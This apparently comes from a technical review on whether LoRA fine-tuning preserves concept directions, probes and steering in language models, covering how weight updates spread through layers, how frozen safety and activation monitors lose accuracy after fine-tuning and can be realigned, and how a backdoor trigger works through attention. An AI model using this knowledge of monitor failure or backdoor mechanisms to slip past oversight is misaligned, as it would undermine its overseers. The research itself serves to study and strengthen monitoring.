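*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* provides better evidence that placement matters. It divided the singular components of tuned matrices into dominant, intermediate and trailing groups, then restored the original singular vectors in one group at a time. For all six adapter methods tested, restoring the dominant group reduced forgetting the most on average, even in some cases where it was a smaller edit than restoring the other groups. With LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the dominant group lowered the loss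 on general text by 0.025, while restoring the intermediate group raised it by 0.016.

Restoring the dominant group also lowered that model's accuracy on mathematics by 27 points, compared with one point for Qwen2.5-7B. The dominant group is not the same as the intruders, since its vectors can also change by rotating among their old neighbours. The result supports the broader claim that changes to the directions a matrix amplifies most cause more forgetting than changes elsewhere.

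### Forgetting and concept directions

None of these studies tested whether a fixed probe or steering vector from the original model still worked. Pandey compared the average activations for different tasks and found that they stayed more similar to one another under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, but that comparison does not use a fixed classifier. The six-task RoBERTa experiment retrained the classification layer before each test, so it measured whether a new classifier could still do the task.

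Loss on general text is a poor substitute for such a test, because a shift along one concept direction could push every reading past a probe's threshold while barely changing the model's predictions.

Shrinking an intruder to reduce forgetting can disturb a direction that the adapter had not changed. In the random-matrix example with strength 1.5, the intruder's output axis has a cosine of 0.75 with the update's write direction, so 44% of the axis's squared length lies outside the write subspace. A concept direction w can overlap with this remainder even if it is perpendicular to everything the update writes. In that case, the adapter does not change the reading along w at that matrix's output, but rescaling the intruder does.

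## Does a change confined in the weights stay confined in the activations?

A LoRA update can only add vectors from its write subspace to the output of the matrix it modifies. But concept directions are in the residual stream, and most matrices in a transformer do not write there directly. To tell whether an adapter disturbs a concept direction w, one has to trace the change from the adapted matrix to the stream, and then through the later frozen layers.

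### From each matrix to the stream

Suppose an adapter modifies one matrix in a transformer block and the block's input stays the same. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* that adapters on the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down-projection write directly to the residual stream, while adapters on the other matrices affect it only through the block's frozen computation.

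In the direct case, the update adds only vectors in the column space of B, so it doesn't change the activation's component along a direction w perpendicular to the columns of B at that point.

An update to the value matrix passes through the frozen output matrix first. Attention has several heads, and each head averages the value vectors of the tokens it attends to, using its own weights. Its own block of the output matrix then maps this average into the stream. Let B_j be the rows of B that feed head j, O_j that head's block of the output matrix, and x̄_j the head's weighted average of the token inputs. The change in the stream is

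(α/r) Σ_j O_j B_j A x̄_j

Each product O_jB_j has at most r independent columns, so each head can write in up to r directions. Heads usually attend to different tokens, so these directions can add up across heads. If all heads had the same attention weights, the total would be at most r. Gemma-2-9B has 16 query heads in each layer, so a rank-4 value update there can write in up to 64 independent directions in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream. One can still compute all of these directions from the trained weights and compare them with w.

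Query and key updates have no such limit. They change the attention weights, which come from a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive weights that sum to one) of the inner products between queries and keys. Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and an update raises the first token's score by 1.39. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the head's output changes by

0.3 (v₁ − v₂)

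where v₁ and v₂ are the value vectors of the two tokens. The direction of this change depends on which tokens they are, and B has no influence on it except through the weights. If the update moves attention from "terrible" to "excellent", the reading along a sentiment direction may well rise. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) makes a similar point when it notes that large LoRA updates to queries and keys can affect how a model allocates evidence.

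The effect of an update to the first matrices of the feed-forward part passes through a nonlinear function before the down-projection. Suppose two hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a rank-one update adds 1 to both units before ReLU is applied. The update changes only the first unit's output for an input that gives the units values of 2 and −3, and only the second's for an input that gives −3 and 2. The down-projection maps these two changes to different directions in the residual stream, so a rank-one update can change the stream in two directions, and in many more when there are thousands of hidden units.

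| Adapted matrix | First effect of the update | Directions it can reach in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Adds to the stream | At most r |
| Feed-forward down-projection | Adds to the stream | At most r |
| Value | Changes the vectors that heads average | Up to r per head |
| Query, key | Changes which tokens a head attends to | Any that the head can write |
| Feed-forward gate and up-projection | Changes hidden units before or at the nonlinearity | Not limited by r |

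The limits in the table apply to one adapted matrix in one block. An adapter usually modifies many matrices, and the changes to earlier ones alter the inputs to later ones.

### A two-dimensional example

The next layer can undo perpendicularity even when an adapter writes directly to the stream. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the concept is axis 1, so that the reading is h₁. The original activation is (1, 0). The adapter adds 1 to axis 2, which gives (1, 1), and the reading is still 1. The next layer is frozen and adds

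2 ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

to axis 1. Without the adapter, h₂ is 0 and the layer adds nothing, so the reading stays at 1. With the adapter, h₂ is 1 and the layer adds 1, so the reading becomes 2. The adapter never wrote along the concept direction, and no weight in the next layer changed.

The effect isn't proportional to the size of the update. An adapter that adds 0.5 to axis 2 leaves the final reading at 1, while one that adds 2 raises it to 4. The effect also varies between texts, even though the adapter adds the same vector each time. If the original activation is (1, −1), adding 1 to axis 2 gives (1, 0), and the reading stays at 1.

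A calculation based on small changes would miss this, because the next layer's derivative with respect to h₂ is zero at the original activation (1, 0). The layer responds to h₂ only once h₂ exceeds 0.5.

### Normalisation

Normalisation can change a reading without any nonlinear feed-forward unit. Many current models use RMSNorm, which *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) defines as

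RMSNorm(x) = x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

where d is the number of coordinates and ε is a tiny constant. Leaving out ε, the activation (1, 0) becomes (1.41, 0), and (1, 1) stays (1, 1). The adapter's addition along axis 2 has lowered the normalised reading along axis 1 from 1.41 to 1. In general, adding a vector half as long as the activation and perpendicular to it shrinks every other normalised component by about 11%. Later layers read the normalised activation, so this matters to them even if the researcher's own probe reads the raw one.

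A few model families also normalise before writing. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes how Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise the output of each attention and feed-forward part before adding it to the stream. In these models, even an update to the output matrix or the down-projection is not confined to the column space of B. If the part's original output is y and the adapter adds δ, the vector that enters the stream changes by

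δ/rms(y + δ) + y [1/rms(y + δ) − 1/rms(y)]

where rms is the root mean square of the coordinates. The second term is a multiple of y, which differs from text to text. With y = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), the change is (−0.41, 1), so the adapter has lowered the reading along axis 1 without writing there. RMSNorm layers usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, which can tilt δ itself. A check of w against the columns of B is therefore exact for the stream only in models without this extra step.

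### What frozen layers do with a small change

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how layers transmit small changes in three language models. They ran 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B and computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to a very small change in its input.

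In Llama, the early layers strongly rotate changes. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions in which they emerge. The overlap was about 0.04 in layer 2 and 0.70 in layer 29. An overlap of 1 means the two subspaces are the same, and 0.016 is expected by chance. An adapter in an early layer might therefore write a change perpendicular to w that the next few layers turn towards w. In late layers, more of a change stays in the directions the adapter wrote to.

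They then multiplied the Jacobians together to follow a change from the first layer to the last. The product had an effective rank of 6.7 in Llama, out of 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo, it was about 42 after training and 326 before, so training had created most of the bottleneck. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven input directions "survive end-to-end" in Llama. This is too strong, because effective rank weights each direction by its squared amplification, so directions that the network transmits weakly hardly count even though they still get through.

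Because of the bottleneck, perpendicularity to a concept direction in an early layer is weaker evidence that a change will leave the concept undisturbed. Whatever direction a small early change starts in, much of it is likely to come out along the same few directions, and it can then shift the activation along any concept direction that has a component along those. But as the two-dimensional example shows, a Jacobian only describes small changes around the original activation, and a trained adapter may make large ones.

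Other measurements suggest that a single disturbance does not keep growing through the network. *Chaos in reason* (2026) perturbed one token and found that the change grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle, and shrank near the end. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the initial size (a fitted exponent of 0.993). *GEMS* (2026) added a steering vector in layers 9 to 20 of a model. The stream's norm (its length as a vector) rose to 3.4 times its usual value at layer 18 but was down to 1.09 times by layer 31. However, an activation of nearly normal length can still point in a different direction.

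### Adapters that behave like a steering vector

The narrowest change so far comes from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. For every task the paper plots, its adapters added nearly parallel vectors at all 40 tokens tested. These were rank-64 adapters on the down-projection of one layer of Gemma 3 12B, so they could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. The tasks require a model to draw conclusions that its training data never states. In one, the model learns to choose the risky option in many scenarios and is then tested on whether it describes itself as risky. In another, it learns distances from an unnamed city and is then tested on whether it can identify the city.

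The study also averaged the directions each adapter had added into a steering vector and applied it to the original model. On a task about an unnamed numerical function, this matched the adapter in early layers, but less reliably and with worse generalisation. The part of the update that depends on the input may therefore contribute to the adapter's performance. However, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, scaled adapters and steering vectors by a multiplier m in two instruction-tuned models and found that behaviour responded to m in much the same way for both methods. The model's preference for a concept first changed roughly in proportion to m and then levelled off, while its general competence fell as m moved further from zero in either direction.

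Adding the same vector to one layer can affect the model differently on different prompts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* trained a steering vector on a task with a backdoor, in which the model should act riskily only when the prompt contains a trigger. The same vector was added at the last token of every prompt, but the model still learned to respond to the trigger on new prompts of the same kind. Replacing the last token's queries in all layers with those of the original model stopped the backdoor from working. The vector thus seems to act by changing what later layers attend to, so that its effect depends on whether the prompt contains the trigger.

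For the function tasks, the researchers also computed a concept direction by subtracting the activation on a function's code name from the average activation on text about the real function. The trained steering vectors had very low cosines with this direction, and vectors from different random seeds had low cosines with one another. An update can evidently make a model act on a concept while writing almost perpendicular to the direction a researcher would compute for it. A small cosine between w and the write subspace is therefore weak evidence that the adapter leaves the concept unchanged.

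The study measured these parallel vectors in single-layer adapters, at the output of the adapted component and before Gemma 3's output normalisation. It also trained adapters on the feed-forward matrices of every layer. These adapters failed almost completely at inferring the functions and cities, and the study does not report whether the vectors they added were parallel. Masiak and colleagues found a less compact structure in ordinary LoRA adapters trained to contain a backdoor. The smallest set of adapter components that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor included at least half of the adapter. The choice of components could partly explain this, because one can mix the columns of B and the rows of A without changing their product, so a behaviour that occupies one direction can appear to involve many components.

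### Adapters in every layer

Prasanth K measured the change in the residual stream. He trained adapters of ranks 4 to 32 on the query, key, value and output matrices in all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. He then ran the same texts through the original and tuned models and subtracted one model's residual stream from the other's at six layers.

He also used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares how two sets of activations arrange the same texts relative to one another. CKA is 1 if the arrangements match and near 0 if they are unrelated.

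| Layer | Length of change, rank 4 | Length of change, rank 32 | CKA of original and tuned stream, rank 32 | CKA of original stream and change, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 22 | 0.998 | 0.328 |
| 18 | 61 | 74 | 0.960 | 0.052 |
| 22 | 81 | 93 | 0.955 | 0.093 |
| 32 | 188 | 193 | 0.973 | 0.568 |
| 38 | 321 | 331 | 0.950 | 0.676 |

Between layers 5 and 38, the change grew 18-fold in length at rank 4 and 15-fold at rank 32. Prasanth K takes this to mean that the adapter's influence grows with depth. He writes the change as (α/r)BAx and calls the measured difference the exact contribution of the adapter. The formula holds only for the output of one adapted matrix whose input has not changed. By layer 38, the difference combines the updates of 39 layers with the frozen layers' responses to all of them. Gemma 2 also applies extra normalisation to the output of each part of a layer.

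Some of the growth may follow from the growth of the residual stream itself. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that the stream's norm should rise with depth because every layer adds to the stream, and that this makes it harder for later layers to change the stream's direction. The size of the rise varies a lot between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a factor of 1.5 over the layers it analysed in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B. In the 46-layer Gemma model of *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the norm is about 940 at the first layer, 3,300 at layer 12 and 29,200 at layer 42. Between depths comparable to Prasanth K's layers 5 and 38, the norm in that model grows by a factor of between 9 and 31.

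If Gemma-2-9B is similar, an 18-fold increase could leave the change at about the same fraction of the stream throughout. If it is more like Gemma-2-2B, the relative change grew about twelvefold. The CKA between the original and tuned streams fell from 0.998 to 0.950, which suggests some relative growth, but CKA is too indirect to measure how much. Dividing each change by the length of the original activation would measure that growth directly. Switching off the adapters in all but one layer would then show how much of the remaining growth comes from accumulated updates and how much from amplification by frozen layers.

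Prasanth K also found that the change varied in all 3,584 coordinates, and concluded that it was not confined to a low-dimensional subspace. This does not follow, because a rank-one update that adds a varying amount of a single vector b changes every coordinate if b has no zero entries. To estimate how many directions the changes occupy, one could collect them into a matrix and compute its singular values. The number may well be large, since there are adapters on queries and keys in every layer, but the reported variances do not establish this.

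### Are the new features unlike the old ones?

Prasanth K's main claim is that the features an adapter adds are geometrically separate from those of the original model. This is based partly on a comparison of the old and new dictionaries of directions, in which the cosines and angles are close to chance level. The median cosine between a new direction and its closest match is about 0.066, the same as for random directions. The average is slightly higher because a small minority of directions have much closer matches.

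Results at chance level could mean that the adapter writes in directions unrelated to the original features, or that most of the new dictionary is noise. Sparse autoencoders usually start with random directions, and any that training never uses will keep random cosines with the original features. Prasanth K aimed for 20 to 50 of the 16,384 new directions to be active for a given token, but we can't tell from this target how many were ever active. He acknowledges that he did not compare two dictionaries trained separately on the original model, which would have shown how similar such dictionaries normally are.

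A second argument rests on reconstructing the changes with the original model's dictionary. The error was larger than the change at every layer and rank, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. But the dictionary was trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. Its output includes a constant offset, which alone could be larger than a short change. This would fit the errors, which were largest at layer 5, where the changes were shortest, and mostly fell with depth.

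Prasanth K warns that tools trained on the original model may miss what an adapter adds. A fairer test would apply the old dictionary to the tuned model's complete activations and see whether its reconstructions get worse. His own CKA results also make the change look less separate from the original activations. At layer 38, the change had a CKA of about 0.68 with the original stream, so texts that were similar before tuning tended to receive similar changes. The adapter could still be writing in new directions, because an update can depend closely on the original activation and still add something unrelated to it. On test prompts, the adapted model produced the same outputs as the original, which Prasanth K names as the main limitation because it prevented him from testing the features by steering.

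### Size and rank

In Prasanth K's measurements, the rank made little difference to the size of the change. Rank 32 has eight times as many directions available as rank 4, but its change was only 3% longer at layer 38 and 23% longer at layer 5.

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) applied changes in the form of LoRA updates to 16 language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, varying rank and scale separately. The changes seem to be random rather than trained, since Raju gives an initialisation scale and describes no training. For each model, Raju computed the cosine distances between all pairs of texts at the final layer, before and after the change, and defined drift as one minus the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

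At a fixed scale of 0.01, drift rose from 0.2% at rank 1 to 15.3% at rank 64, though it was higher at rank 4 (4.7%) than at rank 8 (2.9%). At a fixed rank of 8, raising the scale from 0.001 to 0.1 increased drift from about 0.1% to 44%. Raju concludes that the update's magnitude, not just its rank, determines its impact.

His rank experiment may have measured the effect of the update's size. If A and B are random and the multiplier is the same at every rank, the total size of BA grows with the square root of r, so a rank-32 update is about twice as large as a rank-8 one. If the scale applies to only one of the two factors, doubling it at rank 8 also doubles the update. The drift in that case was 9.5%, close to the 8.6% at rank 32 with the original scale. On this reading, rank had little effect beyond making the update larger. Koubbi and colleagues similarly found that rank had little effect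 on the loss on ordinary text when they added random matrices of equal total size. Trained updates can behave differently, because training determines their directions.

Drift in Raju's sense is also a poor guide to whether a particular concept direction is preserved. It depends only on the distances between texts, which would not change if all final-layer activations were rotated. The drift would be zero even though the reading along a fixed w could change completely. In two dimensions, for example, a 90-degree rotation moves a concept on axis 1 to axis 2, and a probe that reads axis 1 no longer detects it.

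## How well do fixed probes and directions hold up when an adapter is trained?

In direct tests, LoRA training often makes a fixed probe noticeably worse. In most of these cases the model still represents the concept, and a new or corrected probe can read it. There is much less evidence on steering. Some of the most relevant experiments trained the whole model instead of an adapter, so their results may not carry over to LoRA.

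### Three ways a fixed probe can fail

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the concept lies along axis 1. Readings on that axis average −1 for texts without the concept and 1 for texts with it, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe with w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0 then has an AUROC of 0.92.

An adapter that adds 3 to every reading makes the old threshold useless but leaves AUROC at 0.92, as in the six-review example. Raising the threshold to 3 repairs the probe.

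If the adapter instead rotates the difference between the two groups by 60 degrees, the gap along axis 1 shrinks from 2 to 1 and AUROC falls to 0.76. Changing the threshold cannot restore the AUROC, but fitting a new probe to the tuned model's activations brings it back to 0.92.

Finally, the adapter might give both groups the same average activation and leave no other difference between them. A new probe would then do no better than chance. In a real model, chance accuracy would show only that a linear probe can't detect the concept, since the model could still encode it nonlinearly.

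| What happened | AUROC of the old direction | Refit only the threshold | Refit the whole probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations shifted past the threshold | Unchanged | Repairs the probe | Also works |
| Direction rotated | Falls | Doesn't help | Repairs the probe |
| Information gone | Falls | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

The angle between the mean differences in the two models measures rotation, but it misses some failures. Suppose the adapter adds the same amount to both coordinates of each text. This amount is unrelated to the concept and varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1.73. The spread of the readings doubles and AUROC falls to 0.76, as it did with the 60-degree rotation, although the mean difference has not rotated. A new probe reaches about 0.86, because it can use the second coordinate to subtract part of what the adapter added. The fitted probes are therefore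 worth comparing as well as the mean differences.

### Frozen probes after LoRA training

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after rank-16 LoRA training. The probes read the last token of a prompt at six layers to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and prompts that a model should refuse. The refusal probes used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that contain similar alarming words.

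Each model had three LoRA adapters, one trained to follow general instructions, one to refuse unsafe requests, and one to remove personal information from text. A fourth adapter was trained with QLoRA to refuse unsafe requests. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the LoRA tests and 54% of the QLoRA tests. The median loss was 0.037 for LoRA and 0.057 for QLoRA. About one test in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. Compressing the model without training an adapter caused a drop of 0.05 or more in only 2% of tests.

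A uniform shift in the readings would leave AUROC unchanged, so it can't explain these losses. The old thresholds may also have failed in tests where AUROC held up. Duan reports recall at fixed false-positive rates, but calculating it normally means choosing a new threshold for each model.

How often probes had large drops depended heavily on the concept. Across all tests, including those on compressed models, 57% of the personal-information probes and 8% of the refusal probes lost at least 0.05. Compression caused 16 of the 768 large drops, so the rate under adapter training alone must be 82% to 86% for personal information and 8% to 12% for refusal.

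Duan suggests that the personal-information probes did badly partly because some adapters were trained on text containing personal information. This can't be the main reason, because even if every test with those adapters failed, at least three quarters of the tests with other adapters must have failed too. Researchers therefore can't assume that a probe will still work just because the adapter's task is unrelated to the probe's concept.

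These percentages are less precise than they would be with 1,680 independent tests. The tests after fine-tuning use only eight trained adapters, four per model. Duan tested each LoRA adapter separately and merged into the weights, with nearly identical results, and fitted five probes on overlapping samples of the same data. The 95% interval of 40% to 47% for LoRA treats all these tests as independent. In a separate check with three training seeds for the refusal adapter, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

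### What refitting and realignment recover

Duan refitted probes on the tuned models' activations in 42 cases to find out whether the information was gone. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the concepts were usually still linearly readable.

Duan also repaired probes without any new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map that turns each tuned activation back into something close to the original one. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activation. For an affine map, which combines a matrix M with a constant vector c, the reading is

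w·(Mh + c) = (Mᵀw)·h + w·c

This is equivalent to probing the tuned model with a new direction, Mᵀw, and lowering the threshold by w·c. A successful repair therefore shows that the tuned model still has the information, but not that the original direction still works.

All 111 probes that needed repair met Duan's criterion of recovering at least half the lost AUROC or reaching 0.70. The second condition is weak, because a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would meet it without any repair. The recovered scores are more convincing. Personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. When Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts before fitting the map, the probes did much worse than with no repair.

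Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found similar drift when training whole models without adapters. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and an affine map restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. Correcting the rest required a map that also distorts lengths or angles, with a change of rank about 16 to 64.

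This result comes from full training, so it doesn't show that an adapter would break a probe as quickly. Duan's adapter results also show that a map fitted without labels can repair the probe, but they don't separate rotation from other distortions.

In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to imperfect reconstructions of themselves. The model lost information that the reconstructions left out, and newly fitted probes also became less accurate. Perplexity did not change, so monitoring only the model's predictions would not have revealed the loss. This was again full training, with an unusual objective that an ordinary adapter wouldn't have.

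### Probes that read angles

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested a probe designed to keep working when the model changes. The probe classifies each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. One version uses a single layer, and another joins the activations of six layers into one vector before computing the angles.

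They trained these probes and standard ones on XSTest, using Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then froze the probes. Next, they used LoRA or QLoRA to train the models to refuse unsafe requests, with 256 or 512 examples. The losses below are in AUROC points (one point is 0.01), and each range covers the two training-set sizes.

| Model and adapter | Standard probe | Angles, one layer | Angles, six layers joined |
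|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | 8.0–9.7 | 4.0–6.8 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | 9.3–9.8 | 7.1–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 5.1–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | 4.8–5.8 | 6.7–7.5 | 0.1–1.2 |

The six-layer version lost the least in every case. Angles alone do not explain this, because the single-layer version did worse than a standard probe on the 7B model. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, but the comparison does not include a standard probe that reads all six layers. On the 3B model, part of the QLoRA loss may also come from compression, which lowered the standard probe's score by 3.6 points without any training.

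Recomputing the anchors with the tuned model should help if the adapter moved the anchors and the test prompts together. Doing so roughly halved the losses of the single-layer probes on the 7B model, but often made the six-layer probes worse. With LoRA on 512 examples, it raised the six-layer loss on the 3B model from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

The standard probes' losses are hard to reconcile with Duan's results, in which XSTest probes were the most stable of the four kinds, with a median loss of 0.5 points. Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B and adapters trained on refusal. However, Duan's median also covers compressed models and other adapters. Bakker and Louizos average over layers, so large losses at a few layers would raise their figure but could leave Duan's median almost unchanged. Differences in the refusal data or the strength of training could account for the rest of the gap. One test of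 an adapter therefore doesn't reliably predict the result of another, even for the same concept and model.

### Rotation that does little harm

Tsatsos (2026) reports in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that probes held up much better after much heavier training. Tsatsos trained XSTest probes on four base models and applied them to reasoning models that the AI company DeepSeek had distilled from the same bases. DeepSeek did this by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples written by a stronger model. Tsatsos does not describe the training as LoRA, so we can't apply the results directly to adapters.

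| Base model | Rotation of the mean difference | Probe on base model | Same probe after distillation | New probe after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The direction turned by more than 30 degrees in every model, but the old probe's AUROC changed by about one point at most. That change slightly understates the harm, because the distilled models separate the two classes better than the base models do. The old probe scored 0.6 to 3.3 points lower than a new probe on the same distilled model.

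Simple geometry explains why a large angle can cost so little. If both classes form round normal clouds whose centres are D standard deviations apart, a probe along the line between the centres has

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe at an angle θ to that line sees a gap of only D cos θ. For the distilled Qwen2.5-14B, the new probe's AUROC of 0.923 corresponds to a gap of about 2.02. Turning the probe by 31.2 degrees would reduce the gap to 1.72 and AUROC to 0.889. The old probe did better than that, with 0.903, and the other three also beat this prediction. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's own weight vector, where the probe can't see it.

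The instruction-tuned versions of the same four base models gave similar results, with rotations of 17 to 34 degrees and changes in AUROC between −0.6 and +2.7 points. Across both kinds of model, the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. Tsatsos also built directions from labels unrelated to safety, and most of these rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so a rotation of 30 degrees seems ordinary for this kind of training.

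These results don't show that distillation degrades probe performance less than LoRA does, because the studies measured probes differently. Tsatsos tested only one concept, chose the layer that worked best in the base model, and averaged activations over the last eight tokens. Duan used a single token at six fixed layers, some of which may have been poor places to read the concept.

### Readings that move past the threshold

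Tsatsos also kept the old threshold and applied the probes to benign prompts that sound harmful, taken from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models, although AUROC on that benchmark fell by at most 1.5 points and rose in two of the four families. A general rise in the readings would explain both results. One could test this by refitting only the threshold on the distilled models and checking whether the false-alarm rate returns to its old level.

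The new threshold should be set on the kind of text the probe will be used on. A threshold that Tsatsos chose to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even though the model was unchanged.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can easily shift readings in this way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow domain strongly biases activations, even on unrelated text. The single-layer adapters in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, which added nearly parallel vectors, could push readings past a threshold in the same way. However, neither Duan nor Bakker and Louizos report how often the old threshold failed after LoRA training, which an operator with a fixed alarm would most want to know.

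Original and tuned activations can have a high cosine similarity and still differ enough to change a probe's reading. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained all the parameters of Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks separately, and the average cosine stayed at 0.96 or above. But if an activation keeps its length of 100, a cosine of 0.96 means it has gained a component of 28 perpendicular to the original, which could overwhelm a reading of a few units.

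Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. Each of its features has its own direction and a threshold below which the feature is zero, so the autoencoder works somewhat like a large collection of fixed probes. The average cosine between the old and new feature values fell as low as 0.557. The model was fully fine-tuned, but the geometric point holds for adapters too.

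### New directions and weaker ones

A refitted probe can succeed because training created a new signal, rather than because the old one survived. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) asked whether LoRA creates new discriminative directions or reshapes existing ones, using a task in which the model must identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word. They found that LoRA created new directions in the middle layers, concentrated at the tokens that matter for the task, which they call "subspace extension". They think this explains why the tuned models did well in the training domain but transferred poorly to others.

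This is evidence about what LoRA adds, not about whether a fixed probe from the original model would still work. The old direction can keep its meaning while the adapter adds a second one, or it can stop working while a refitted probe succeeds by using the new direction. Duan's refitted probes can't distinguish these cases, but the label-free realignment gives some reassurance because it fits the tuned activations to the original ones without using the concept's labels.

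Refitted probes with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in robustness. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained LoRA adapters for a 16-layer OLMo model on moral stories, on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on ordinary text. Newly fitted probes for moral content reached a peak accuracy between 74% and 75% in all three cases. Reblitz-Richardson then added increasing random noise to the activations until each layer's probe fell below 60% accuracy.

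The probes tolerated an average noise level of 5.63 after training on bare statements, compared with 6.94 and 7.38 in the other two cases. The test used only five noise levels, and the two highest were 3 and 10. These averages would result if 10 of the 16 layers scored 3 after training on statements, compared with six or seven in the other cases, and all other layers scored 10. If so, the difference comes from three or four layers dropping one step on a coarse scale. This is only slight evidence that adapters can weaken a representation without lowering probe accuracy, and it is not evidence about frozen probes.

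### Steering built into the weights

One can steer a model by editing its weights before fine-tuning instead of adding a vector each time the model runs. For example, to suppress a concept with unit direction w, one can replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with (I − wwᵀ)W, which can't write along w. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits that suppress refusal or encourage short answers survive later training in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

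The edit that suppressed refusal lost an average of 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning, but only 2% under reinforcement learning from human feedback. Glass and colleagues attribute the loss to how strongly the training pushes against the steered behaviour, which depends on both the data and the algorithm. They do not specify that the training used LoRA, so these figures can't be treated as measurements of adapters.

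On average, training restored only 0.4% of what the weight edit had removed, even though much of the behaviour came back. The edit had removed the row vector wᵀW, which determines how strongly each input produces output along w. A later update ΔW adds wᵀΔW, whose cosine with wᵀW averaged 0.071. This is small, though larger than expected by chance for inputs of 4,096 dimensions. If the restored share is the projection of wᵀΔW onto wᵀW, these averages imply that the update produced output along w at roughly 6% of the original strength, mostly in response to different inputs.

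*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the same experiments, suggests that fine-tuning develops alternative pathways that reduce the edit's effect. This is plausible, since a model could learn to refuse using directions that the edit did not change. The small recovery in the weights does not identify those pathways, but it does show that checking whether a steering edit remains in the weights cannot replace testing the model's behaviour.

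### Loss and overlap with the update

Because an adapter's update is low-rank, a natural question is whether probes fail more often when their directions overlap with what the adapter writes. No published study appears to measure both the loss along a concept direction and that direction's overlap with the trained update subspace, although one may exist.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) comes close to addressing this question. It compares safety-training updates with a model's original weights and finds that, in most modules, LoRA updates overlap with the original weights slightly less than full fine-tuning updates do. It suggests that LoRA may therefore interfere less with the weights used for reasoning. But the comparison doesn't use a fixed probe, and an update's overlap with a whole weight matrix doesn't show how much it overlaps with one concept direction.

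Duan tried to predict which probes would fail using information available before testing the tuned model, including the concept, the layer, the kind of training, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the class averages. When Duan held out a concept, a model or a kind of update, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC was about 0.67 to 0.72. None of these features comes from the adapter's weights. Adding each probe's overlap with the trained write subspaces would directly test whether overlap matters.

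## Can orthogonality show in advance that a direction will survive?

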